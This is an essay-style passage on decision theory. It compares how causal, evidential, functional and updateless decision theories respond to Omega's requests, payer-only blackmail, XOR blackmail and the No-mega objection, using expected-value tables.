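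Under the altered rule, paying is possible and may be sensible even for a follower of CDT. Paying causes Omega to give the real her $1,000 if she is the simulation, and loses her $100 if she is real. If she cares about the real person's money, she should pay when she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 11. If she is certain that she is a payer and that Omega is perfect, she can deduce that she is the simulation, because Omega never asks real payers.

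That is a reasonable solution to a different problem. To restore the original problem, one reader stipulated that the simulated Omega is never wrong either. It too may ask only people who will refuse, so it has to run its own simulation before it asks, which leads to an endless series of simulations. The solution isn't available if Omega predicts people without asking any copy of them.

### What if you leave it to chance?

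You could also answer at random. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a formula for a Newcomb predictor facing an agent who takes one box with probability p. Carried over to Omega, with p as your probability of paying, it makes the probability that Omega predicts payment

p × (2q − 1) + (1 − q).

If Omega is only guessing, your chance of getting the $1,000 is one half whatever you do. If Omega is perfect, your chance is p, the probability that you pay, so a person who pays half of the time gets the $1,000 half of the time.

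The contradiction then disappears. Someone who decides by tossing a coin may hear the request and pay without proving Omega wrong, because Omega correctly forecast a 50% chance of paying. One reader argued that the request makes sense only if the person hearing it is at least a little unpredictable.

However, randomising makes you poorer. If you pay with probability p, your average against a perfect Omega is p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × p × $100. Paying half of the time is worth $475, while always paying is worth $1,000. At any accuracy above 50%, a graph of the average against p curves upwards, so the best choice is either never to pay or always to pay, and above 52.4% it is always to pay. Someone who pays 99% of the time against a perfect Omega averages $989.01, almost the same as someone who always pays and faces an Omega that is right 99% of the time.

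Another reader noticed that this has the same structure as the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed one. He therefore has to turn off with the same probability at both. Omega's forecast corresponds to the first exit and its request to the second. Turning off at the first is worth $1,000, turning off at the second costs $100, and driving past both is worth nothing. You would like to turn off only at the first exit, but your disposition has to be the same at both.

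The formula assumes that Omega matches your probabilities, but Omega might instead just want to be right as often as possible. In that case, if you pay with probability 51% and it can't foresee how your randomising device will come out, it will predict that you pay and give you $1,000 every time. Someone certain to pay would get the same. Randomising helps only if Omega sometimes misjudges whether you are more likely to pay or refuse. If it does so 1% of the time, you lose $51 on average in those cases instead of $100, a gain of 49 cents averaged over all cases. Omega could prevent this by treating everyone who randomises as a refuser.

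You can gain more if your device is something that Omega can foresee and you can't. A trick devised for transparent boxes ties your choice to the stock market. Suppose you resolve to pay if and only if the market rises today, and you have until evening to answer. If a perfect Omega gives you $1,000 in the morning, you know the market will rise. If it asks you for $100, you know the market will fall, and you will refuse. An investor could make far more than $1,000 by trading on either message.

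### Transparent boxes and the desert

Readers often treat the refuser-only request as a simpler form of two older problems. It does share their main feature, which is that you learn how the predictor has treated you before you make the choice that treatment depended on. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the two older problems differ from ordinary Newcomb only in that you see the prediction before you choose.

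In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, you can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The condition that both boxes are full matters because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, if she simply predicted whether you would take one box, you could decide to take one box if and only if the million is missing, and she would be wrong whatever she did.

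A follower of EDT, like a follower of CDT, takes both boxes once she sees the million. She would pay for a blindfold, because she would take only one box if she couldn't see what was in it. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million. She does slightly better than in the ordinary problem, because if the predictor errs and leaves the second box empty, she can see that and take the $1,000. At 99% accuracy, this adds $10 to her average winnings.

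In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert without any cash. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if you will pay her from a cash machine when you arrive. In LessWrong's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the price is $100 and both of you are perfectly selfish. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the price is $1,000, the driver is 99% accurate, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They can foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

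A second entry called *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, as long as the better chance of survival is worth more to you than the fare. With Yudkowsky and Soares' figures, payers do better at any accuracy above about 50.03%, assuming the driver is equally accurate about everyone.

The table compares the three problems, counting leaving the $1,000 behind as "paying". The averages assume that the predictor is 99% accurate and that anyone who sees an empty box takes the $1,000.

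| | Refuser-only request | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your position when you choose | You have missed $1,000 | You can see the million | You are safe in the city |
| Who gets to choose, if the predictor is perfect | Only refusers | Only payers (with both boxes full) | Only payers |
| What would prove a perfect predictor wrong | Paying | Refusing | Refusing |
| Average for payers | $989 | $990,010 | −$10,990 |
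| Average for refusers | $10 | $11,000 | −$990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares call the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker "precisely equivalent". One LessWrong reader said that the refuser-only request also has the same structure as the hitchhiker, and is a better example because it doesn't involve trust or promises. The two aren't quite the same, because the hitchhiker pays after the driver has saved her life, whereas Omega asks for money from people it has given nothing.

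A different version of the transparent boxes comes closer. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 if you saw that box empty. If you do see it empty, she is in effect asking you to walk away with nothing, for the sake of a million you would have had if she had expected you to. This is the refuser-only request with a price of $1,000 and a reward of $1,000,000, except that everyone starts $1,000 richer. The equivalent driver would give a free ride to anyone she predicted would hand over their wallet while she drove off without them, and would ask for wallets only from the people she was abandoning.

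Few people would hand that driver their wallets, though many think it obvious that you should pay the one who took you to the city. Schwarz counts FDT's advice about the transparent boxes among its "insane recommendations", even though following that advice at least leaves you with a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would pay the driver who took them to the city but would take both boxes are responding to how the problems are framed, and that such intuitions deserve little trust. They add that the hitchhiker case also has moral overtones, since refusing means betraying someone who saved your life. I think those overtones explain most of the intuition that you should pay. You made the driver a promise and she did you a service, and either would be a reason to pay her even if she were bad at predicting people. You have neither reason to pay Omega, so the common intuition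 about the hitchhiker gives very little support to paying Omega.

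## Should you pay if only people predicted to pay are threatened?

In the refuser-only request, Omega asked only refusers for money, but the blackmailer whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe threatens only people she expects to pay. She has written to tell you that her program is running, and that only your $1,000 can stop it from publishing information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an earlier version with larger sums, in which the target is an artificial agent that trades shares. A researcher who has read the agent's code can release a virus. The virus will crash the market, costing him and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Soares and Fallenstein call this "counterfactual blackmail", a name easily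 confused with counterfactual mugging.

### What each theory recommends when the letter arrives

A follower of CDT reasons that the program is already running and that nothing she does now can change what led to it. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A follower of EDT also pays. She already knows from the letter what the blackmailer forecast, so refusing would only be evidence that she loses $1,000,000.

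Both can see that this makes them attractive targets. A binding commitment to refuse, made before the blackmailer's forecast, would be worth up to $1,000 to either of them, because a perfect blackmailer would then leave them alone.

A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure responded to the letter with "pay". The blackmailer would foresee that, start the program and collect $1,000. If it responded with "refuse", the blackmailer would foresee that and not start the program, so she would lose nothing. She therefore refuses, and a perfect blackmailer never writes to her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she isn't ignoring the letter, because she uses it to identify which output she is choosing.

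A follower of UDT also refuses, because refusing was the better policy before the letter came. Soares and Fallenstein write that, in a sense, such an agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

A commitment helps a follower of CDT only if she makes it early enough. In a variant called "retro blackmail", the researcher obtains the trading agent's original code before the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher uses the old code to predict whether the agent will do so. An agent that follows CDT won't, because it reasons that rewriting itself now can't affect what the researcher concludes from an old copy, and that if the virus comes anyway, it will be better off able to pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might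 even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it expects the virus either way and would lose $150 million if it had rewritten itself, but $100 million if it hadn't.

### How accurate does the blackmailer have to be?

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, refusers never get the letter and lose nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. They assume that she never overlooks a payer, so payers always get the letter and lose $1,000. Refusers lose $1,000,000 when they get the letter, but this happens so rarely that their average loss is $900. Refusing is better by $100 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after getting the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

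She doesn't refuse at every error rate, though. If the rate were 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second rate as 0.011%, which is probably a slip, because refusers would then lose only $110.)

For a demand c and a harm H, let e be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a refuser. The averages are:

- Payer: −c
- Refuser: −e × H

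Refusing is the better policy if e is below c/H, which here is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Payers lose less if the blackmailer sometimes overlooks them. If she threatens them with probability t, they lose t × c on average, and refusing is better if e/t is below c/H. With these sums, refusing is better only if payers are more than 1,000 times as likely as refusers to get the letter. If her predictions are equally accurate for payers and refusers, that accuracy has to be above H/(H + c), or about 99.9%, for refusing to be better.

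In the coin-toss case and the refuser-only request, Omega had to be right only a little more than half the time. Here even the 99% accuracy of Yudkowsky and Soares' Newcomb predictor isn't enough to make refusing the better policy. Against a blackmailer that accurate, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $990, so followers of FDT and UDT pay, as do followers of CDT and EDT. The threshold is so high because a refuser risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

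Whether you should pay depends on how likely the blackmailer is to threaten a refuser, which can't be judged from the share of threatened people who pay without knowing how many refusers there are. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 people are refusers, and that she threatens every payer and 5% of the refusers. She sends 99,050 letters, and 99.95% of the people who receive them pay. She collects $99 million and loses $50 million on the 50 who refuse, so she still makes a profit. But a refuser has a 5% chance of getting a letter and loses $50,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for a payer. When refusers are rare, a blackmailer can profit without carefully avoiding them, so paying may be the better policy.

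### Why small demands are harder to refuse

The threshold depends on the ratio of the demand to the harm. If the harm is $1,000,000 and the blackmailer never overlooks a payer, the highest error rates at which refusing still breaks even are:

| Demand | Break-even error rate | Refusers she may threaten by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| $100,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
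| $1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When only people predicted to pay are threatened, a smaller demand raises the accuracy the predictor needs before refusing becomes the better policy. Under the other two demand rules, a smaller demand lowers the accuracy at which paying becomes the better policy, so a small demand favours paying under all three. Someone who hands over a dollar without working through the decision theory will usually be following the better policy, unless the predictor is extremely accurate.

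This matters for an example in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, where you can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz assumes that she is extremely reliable but not infallible, and he thinks it would be insane not to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT would pay too, unless the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Most blackmailers whom anyone would call extremely reliable threaten refusers more often than that. Schwarz's objection, that someone already under threat should obviously pay, doesn't depend on the size of the demand, but the $1 makes FDT's advice look stranger than it usually is.

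When the demand is large, refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor is much less accurate. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the researcher demands two-thirds of what the virus would cost the agent, and refusing is the better policy if the researcher is right more than 60% of the time. In a story told online, an emperor who enjoys watching his bear chase people reads faces with 99% accuracy and releases the bear only on those he expects to run. Once the bear is released, you have a 25% chance of escaping if you run and will certainly be killed if you stand still.

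Running takes the place of paying here. Runners face the bear 99% of the time and die in three-quarters of those cases, for a death rate of about 74%. Only 1% of people who would stand still die, because the emperor releases the bear on them only by mistake. Standing still would be the better policy even if he were right only 58% of the time. Few people would find it easy to stand still with the bear already running towards them, however accurate the emperor is.

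### A letter about a disaster that payment can't prevent

In mechanical blackmail, paying stops the program, but Soares and Fallenstein also describe a demand in which paying prevents nothing. They call it evidential blackmail, and later writers call it XOR blackmail. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents it as a story about a house.

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An accurate predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 if she wrote to you. She sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: that you have termites, and that you would pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which logicians use for "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. What happens to each kind of person,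 if the predictor is never wrong, is as follows:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter; −$1,000,000 | Letter; −$1,000 |
| Refuser | Letter; −$1,000,000 | No letter; $0 |

A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because given the letter, paying implies that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

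A follower of CDT refuses, because paying makes her $1,000 poorer whether or not her house has termites. A follower of FDT also refuses, but she thinks that if her procedure had led her to pay, the predictor might not have written to her, whereas a follower of CDT imagines paying and still having both the letter and the termites. Neither thinks that her choice affects the termites.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and a correspondent, explains this another way. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT.) The letter may or may not come, and your house may or may not have termites. An accurate predictor makes two of these four combinations impossible. Your policy determines which two, but it does not affect whether you have termites. If you are a payer, the letter comes only when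 your house is sound, and it costs you $1,000 each time.

If p is the probability of termites, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the value of each option to a follower of FDT as:

- Pay: −$1,001,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × p

Refusing comes out better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, because the first line subtracts $1,000 for a payer even when she has termites. An accurate predictor never asks her for the money in that case. If she pays only when a letter comes, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − p), so it is still the better policy unless termites are certain.

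Refusers do far better than payers with the figures in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. Refusers lose 0.4% of $150 million, or $0.6 million on average. Payers lose the same $0.6 million, plus $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, for an average total of $100.2 million. Out of 1,000 rumours like this, refusers would get the researcher's message 4 times and payers 996 times.

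Refusing is the better policy here even if the predictor is often wrong, because a payer gets nothing for her money. But a follower of EDT pays only if the letter and her choice together are strong enough evidence about the disaster. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, a trading agent that refuses has only a 28% chance of a scandal, an expected loss of about $43 million, so even an agent that follows EDT would keep its $100 million. The researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time to get the money. The sum demanded in the termite letter is much smaller relative to the harm. If the chance of termites is 1%, a predictor who is right 52% of the time can get $1,000 from a follower of EDT.

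### Can a follower of EDT avoid paying?

In an older problem of this kind, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about her health by smoking. But MIRI's *New paper* (2017) points out that changes to EDT that let its followers smoke don't stop them from paying in XOR blackmail.

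Knowing herself well doesn't help, because the letter links the termites to what she does, not to any craving. If she is almost sure that she will pay, she can infer from the letter that her house is almost certainly sound. She still pays the $1,000, because to consider refusing, she has to imagine that the letter came because she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she would refuse only if she gave paying a probability of zero, since she then couldn't consider it.

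Payers and refusers have termites equally often, so refusers end up richer if you count everyone who heard the rumour. One could defend paying by comparing only people who have received the letter, among whom payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Followers of EDT make a similar comparison in Newcomb's problem when they ask people who take both boxes why they aren't rich. But the payers who have received letters look lucky only because the predictor doesn't write to payers with termites.

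In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) make this argument about their own case, which doesn't need a predictor. The philosopher David Lewis had accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". They think XOR blackmail supports his accusation, but that their case supports it more strongly. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He sees two lights, one after the other. Each is normally red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and green otherwise. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red whatever the coin showed. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which light he is looking at, but he is sure that he will always make the same choice when he sees red.

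By paying, John makes red lights more common and therefore less alarming. In a version where the brightness of the lights also varies, so that he never has the same experience twice, a red light means a 90% chance of torture if he is someone who doesn't pay and about 87% if he is someone who does. A follower of EDT pays the dollar for this improvement, although the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send you false warnings as well, which would make each warning less depressing but leave you with just as many migraines.

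The termite letter works in a similar way. For someone who pays, the letter is good news instead of bad, but she has to pay each time it arrives. Before it comes, a follower of EDT can see this too, and she would gladly commit to refusing.

### Why the best policy is sometimes to pay and sometimes to refuse

Suppose you always choose the policy with the best expected result before you know whether a demand will come. The table gives the average results for two levels of predictor accuracy, assuming that it is the same for payers and refusers and that the chance of termites is 1%.

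| Demand | Payer, 99% accuracy | Refuser, 99% accuracy | Payer, 99.99% accuracy | Refuser, 99.99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | +$4,900 | +$50 | +$4,949.50 | +$0.50 |
| Refuser-only request | +$989 | +$10 | +$999.89 | +$0.10 |
| Payer-only threat | −$990 | −$10,000 | −$999.90 | −$100 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,980 | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

If predictions are 99.99% accurate, the principle implies that you should pay Omega in the first two cases and refuse the blackmailer and the letter-writer. Omega gives people money because it expects them to pay, and this money is worth far more than the $100 they sometimes lose. The blackmailer threatens people because she expects them to pay, so you are better off if she expects you to refuse. The letter-writer's forecast affects only when she writes, not whether you have termites, so you gain nothing by paying her.

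At 99% accuracy, the principle recommends paying the blackmailer as well. She still threatens only people she predicts will pay, but she now threatens one refuser in 100 by mistake, and a refuser's average loss is more than ten times a payer's. If a threatener ignored predictions altogether, refusing wouldn't make a threat any less likely, so it would have no advantage to offset the harm.

None of the four theories recommends the same response to every demand, even if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. Followers of CDT pay only the blackmailer, while followers of EDT also pay the letter-writer. Followers of FDT and UDT pay Omega in both of its cases and refuse the other two demands. Someone who never paid a predictor would keep the blackmailer and the letter-writer from profiting, but she would also give up an average of $4,949 whenever Omega tossed its coin.

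## What does the demand reveal about your policy and about the predictor?

The averages worked out so far assume that you know whether you would pay if asked and which rule the predictor follows. People are often unsure of both. Most of these predictors choose whom to approach by forecasting how each person will respond, so a demand is evidence about you and about the predictor.

### Are you a payer or a refuser?

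If you think you are equally likely to pay or refuse, you can use Bayes' rule to revise that opinion when a demand arrives. You multiply your starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a payer is to receive the demand than a refuser. A blackmailer who is right 99% of the time threatens 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, so the ratio is 99 to 1. Your odds of being a payer go from 1:1 to 99:1, which means you should now be 99% sure that you would pay.

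If Omega asks only people it expects to refuse, the ratio is 1 to 99, and its request leaves you with a 1% chance of being a payer. In the coin-toss case, Omega asks everyone on tails, so its request teaches you nothing about yourself. (If the coin had landed heads and Omega had given you $10,000, you could be 99% sure that you were a payer.)

The table also includes the termite letter, with a 1% chance of termites. The last two columns give the probability that you are a payer after you receive the demand, depending on the probability you assigned beforehand.

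| Demand | Chance that a payer gets it | Chance that a refuser gets it | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Refuser-only request | 1% | 99% | 1% | 8% |
| Payer-only threat | 99% | 1% | 99% | 99.9% |
| XOR blackmail | 98% | 2% | 98% | 99.8% |

Learning that you are probably a payer doesn't give you a reason to pay. In *My fundamental question about Omega* (MrHen 2010), an Omega that never errs announces that it has predicted you will give it $5. MrHen concludes that you will. A perfect Omega never makes this announcement to someone who would refuse, so by Bayes' rule anyone who hears it pays with probability 1. But MrHen adds that this restricts when Omega asks, not what you give.

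Yudkowsky similarly argued in the comments that how you would react to such a prediction determines whether you ever hear it. Strangers wouldn't give him $5 if he told them he predicted they would, so he doesn't make that prediction. Another reader said they would pay at once, because they were bound to pay eventually and didn't want a seizure or a lightning strike to cause it. Yudkowsky replied that this made them much more likely to hear the prediction, only because they were frightened enough to pay.

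Like the threat, your sincere intention to refuse is only evidence about whether you are a refuser. Suppose that 99% of refusers and 1% of payers sincerely intend to refuse when they receive a threat. Your intention then favors your being a refuser by 99 to 1, which cancels the 99 to 1 evidence from the threat that you are a payer, and you are back at even odds.

One reader guessed that someone who intended to refuse would have about a 50% chance of paying, even if Omega were wrong only once in a million times. That would be right only if about one in a million of the people who end up paying had first intended to refuse. Surely far more people than that change their minds. If one payer in 1,000 first intended to refuse, and you now intend to refuse, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that you will pay, as Omega predicted.

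### Why would anyone threaten a refuser?

A threat leads someone who is certain of her own policy to a different conclusion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a follower of FDT is certain that she follows it, and hold this fixed even when she imagines acting otherwise. If she also knows that FDT recommends refusing, a threat can't change her opinion of herself, so she has to conclude that the threatener misjudged her or never tried to judge her.

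Which is more likely depends on what threateners are like. Suppose each person meets one potential threatener, who may demand $1,000 and threaten a $1,000,000 loss if the person doesn't pay. Most threateners threaten only people they expect to pay, and their forecasts are wrong once in 10,000 times, but 1% threaten everyone they meet.

Out of a million refusers, 10,000 meet an indiscriminate threatener and receive a threat. The other 990,000 meet a careful one, and 99 of them receive a threat by mistake. A refuser who receives a threat should therefore be about 99% sure that it came from an indiscriminate threatener. Both kinds threaten payers, so a payer who receives a threat should still think there is only about a 1% chance that it came from an indiscriminate one.

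Refusers lose about $10,100 on average, and payers about $1,000. If every threatener were careful, refusers would lose only $100, and refusing would be the better policy by about $900. Refusing and paying break even at a 0.1% risk, and careful threateners already account for a tenth of that risk, so paying becomes the better policy once more than about 9 threateners in 10,000 are indiscriminate.

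This inference is easy to misuse. Suppose that only 5 threateners in 10,000 are indiscriminate. Refusers then lose about $600 on average, so refusing is the better policy by about $400. Yet a refuser who receives a threat should be 83% sure that it came from someone who would have threatened her whatever her policy was. That figure is correct only for people who would still refuse after learning it. If she concluded that her policy had no influence on this threatener and that she could therefore safely pay, she would be a payer. Careful threateners would foresee this, and she would lose $1,000.

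She could do much better if she could tell indiscriminate threateners from careful ones. FDT and UDT don't forbid giving in. In one story from the same circle, Omega's little sister Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another for everybody, and a follower of FDT takes both boxes because her choice doesn't affect their contents. For the same reason, she would pay a threatener she knew to be indiscriminate. In the example where 1% of threateners are indiscriminate, someone who paid those and refused the careful ones would lose only about $109 on average, $10 in payments and $99 from careful threateners' mistaken threats.

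*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends responding to a stone with "Threat" written on it as you would to any other threatener, even if nothing you do seems to affect the stone, on the grounds that people will then throw fewer stones at you. A reader objected that a driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards her, and when an animal too stupid to predict her runs into the road. If she swerves for boulders but not for threats, a threatener gains by looking like a boulder.

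The reply was that the driver should swerve if her swerving has no connection with how many boulders come her way, but not if someone became a boulder to influence drivers. This test is sensible, but it depends on the boulder's history, which a driver usually can't see. It is also hard to apply to an indiscriminate blackmailer, who may threaten everyone because enough people pay, even though no single person's policy affects whom she threatens.

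The post also advises you to refuse if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs. In the example above, someone who followed this advice would lose ten times as much as someone who paid, so the advice is good only where indiscriminate threats are very rare.

### What if another predictor rewards refusers?

The thought experiment stipulates that Omega rewards people who would pay, but one could as easily stipulate a predictor that rewards people who would refuse. In a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invented one called No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega asks you for nothing. It predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

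The reader then imagined a box with a number p written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. If both are never wrong, the averages before you open the box are:

- Payer: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuser: p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33.1%. A later comment put the limit at 9/29, about 31.0%, but that figure is based on paying Omega $1,000 instead of $100. The limit is near a third because Omega rewards payers only on heads, while No-mega rewards refusers every time. If No-mega also tossed a coin and gave nothing on tails, the limit would be about 49.7%.

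Yudkowsky replied that he would get No-mega's money only if it predicted what he would do if he knew about No-mega. Someone who has never heard of No-mega has no reason to refuse Omega because of it. Nesov added that he meant a policy of paying in exactly the situation he described, not of giving $100 to anyone who asks.

In 2020 a LessWrong contributor used No-mega to argue that UDT doesn't recommend paying in Nesov's problem. Before you meet either being, the argument goes, you have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so you should give probability ¼ to Omega with heads, ¼ to Omega with tails and ½ to No-mega. Paying is then worth ¼ × $10,000 − ¼ × $100 = $2,475, and refusing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. When Omega appears, you learn both that you are not dealing with No-mega and that the coin landed tails. A follower of UDT doesn't update on the coin's result, so it seems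 she shouldn't update on Omega's appearance either.

The contributor compared paying Omega to Pascal's wager, in which a person worships one possible god to win an infinite reward and forgets that another god might reward the opposite. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents the same difficulty as a dilemma. If an agent updates on having met Omega, it needs a reason not to update on the coin too. If it doesn't update, the best policy depends on what it believed before it heard of Omega.

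One reply was that the argument proves too much. A different No-mega might give $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega, and another might reward people for betraying their partners in a prisoner's dilemma. If we have to consider beings that a problem doesn't mention, UDT has no definite answer to any problem, so we should read Nesov's problem as excluding them. This is a fair way to read a thought experiment, and it lets UDT give a definite recommendation. It helps less if someone has actually met Omega and has to decide what to think about the beings she hasn't met. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that people usually treat the probabilities stated in a problem as the agent's own prior, as if the agent had come into existence already facing the problem, and asks how the agent came to have the correct prior.

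The same critic suggested that beings with unknown incentives probably cancel out. But Omega and a coin-tossing No-mega don't quite cancel if they are equally likely. Paying is then worth $2,475 and refusing $2,500, because a payer still hands over $100 whenever Omega's coin lands tails. To conclude that you should pay, you need a reason to think Omega is more likely than No-mega.

A reply under *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* defends paying by saying that muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. In the 2020 discussion, another reader tried to show why, using a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A description of No-mega has to include Omega's game and add that No-mega is reasoning about it, so it is longer than a description of Omega. If it takes 100 more bits, No-mega is 2^100 times less likely than Omega.

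The 100 extra bits were only a guess, but two would be enough. Paying is the better policy if No-mega is less than 49.5% as likely as Omega. One extra bit would make it 50% as likely, and two would make it 25% as likely. The argument's weak point is the prior, because a shorter description is a reason to expect Omega only if you have no better information about what sort of predictors exist.

The same defender also argued that a follower of UDT can behave as if she had updated. Suppose she expects a sign offering $5 for pressing a button, with a 75% chance that it says red and a 25% chance that it says green. If she sees green, she presses green without changing her probabilities, because what she does on seeing green makes no difference where the sign says red. The contributor answered that No-mega is different because it forecasts how she would respond to Omega, so her response affects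 what she gets if No-mega exists. I find this answer convincing, and it explains why UDT depends so heavily on the prior. A follower of CDT or EDT can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but a follower of UDT can't, unless she judges her policy from a standpoint where she already knows she is dealing with Omega.

### Could there be a rule that nobody has mentioned?

A 2009 LessWrong post describes an even more awkward case, the Pathological Decision Challenge. Omega gives you a set of standard puzzles, such as Newcomb's problem, and secretly plans to pay you an enormous bonus if you get them all wrong. But you don't get the bonus if you would have failed on purpose had you known about it. Only people who sincerely choose badly can get it, and they lose out whenever they face the same puzzles without the bonus.

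The author didn't think anyone should prepare for this challenge. The author worried that people who keep adjusting their decision theory to win in ever stranger cases might make it worse in ordinary ones, and that nobody had a precise way to separate pathological problems from merely odd ones.

Several readers replied that a being with a secret bonus isn't Omega, because Omega is honest and doesn't conceal a whole category of payoffs. Others pointed out that someone can invent a problem in which any given method of choosing does badly, so what matters is how often such problems come up. These replies deal with the challenge, but they don't supply the missing test, because No-mega can punish payers even if Omega never lies.

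Another reader suggested starting from the assumption that a supposed Omega is a human trying to fool you, then listing the possibilities, including a being that ignores your choice and one with a hidden bonus, and weighing each by its probability. In the coin-toss case, suppose that frauds always ask for $100 and never reward anyone. A genuine Omega gives a payer $10,000 about as often as it asks one for $100, so paying is the better policy if more than 1 request in 100 is genuine. A stranger in the street who claims to be Omega is far less likely than that to be genuine.

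### How could you identify the rule?

Omega explains its rule and never lies. Nobody else who asks for money has earned that much trust, so you would need other evidence of how they choose whom to ask.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how often known payers and known refusers receive the demand. If payers receive it much more often, the predictor is probably threatening people it expects to pay. If refusers receive it much more often, it is probably asking only people it expects to refuse. If the rates are equal, it may be tossing a coin or approaching everyone, and you would need to find out whether it also gives money to people it never asks. For No-mega, you would need to know who received $10,000 without meeting Omega and how they would have responded to Omega.

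Such records would have to include many people who never heard from the predictor. If refusing breaks even when 1 in 1,000 refusers is threatened, a sample of 100 refusers with no threats is only weak evidence that the real rate is lower. You would need about 3,000 refusers with no threats among them to bring the chance of seeing none at the break-even rate down to 5%.

The more a threat costs the person making it, the more reason they have to threaten only people they expect to pay. In *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Omega threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it does so only if it predicts that you will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares' blackmailer has a much stronger reason to be selective, since she herself loses $1,000,000 whenever someone refuses. If she threatened everyone, she would make money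 only if fewer than about 1 person in 1,000 refused. If she has stayed solvent among people who often refuse, she is almost certainly choosing her targets. Someone who sends the same email to a million addresses for free, knowing nothing about the recipients, is almost certainly not choosing them by whether they will pay.

It also helps to ask whether the other party has a reason to carry out the harm besides making its threats work. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* warned against ignoring "threats" such as a bank's warning that it will repossess your house if you don't pay your mortgage. The bank repossesses houses to recover its money, and would do so even if the warning had never persuaded anyone to pay. A reputation for refusing won't protect you, so you should pay.

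Even with this evidence, a refuser would find a threat hard to interpret. If careful threateners mistakenly threaten a refuser once in 10,000 times, an indiscriminate threatener is 10,000 times as likely as a careful one to threaten her. So even if she had excellent evidence that only 1 threatener in 10,000 was indiscriminate, after a single threat she would think it about as likely as not that this threatener was indiscriminate.

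## Is it rational to follow the best policy once the demand has arrived?

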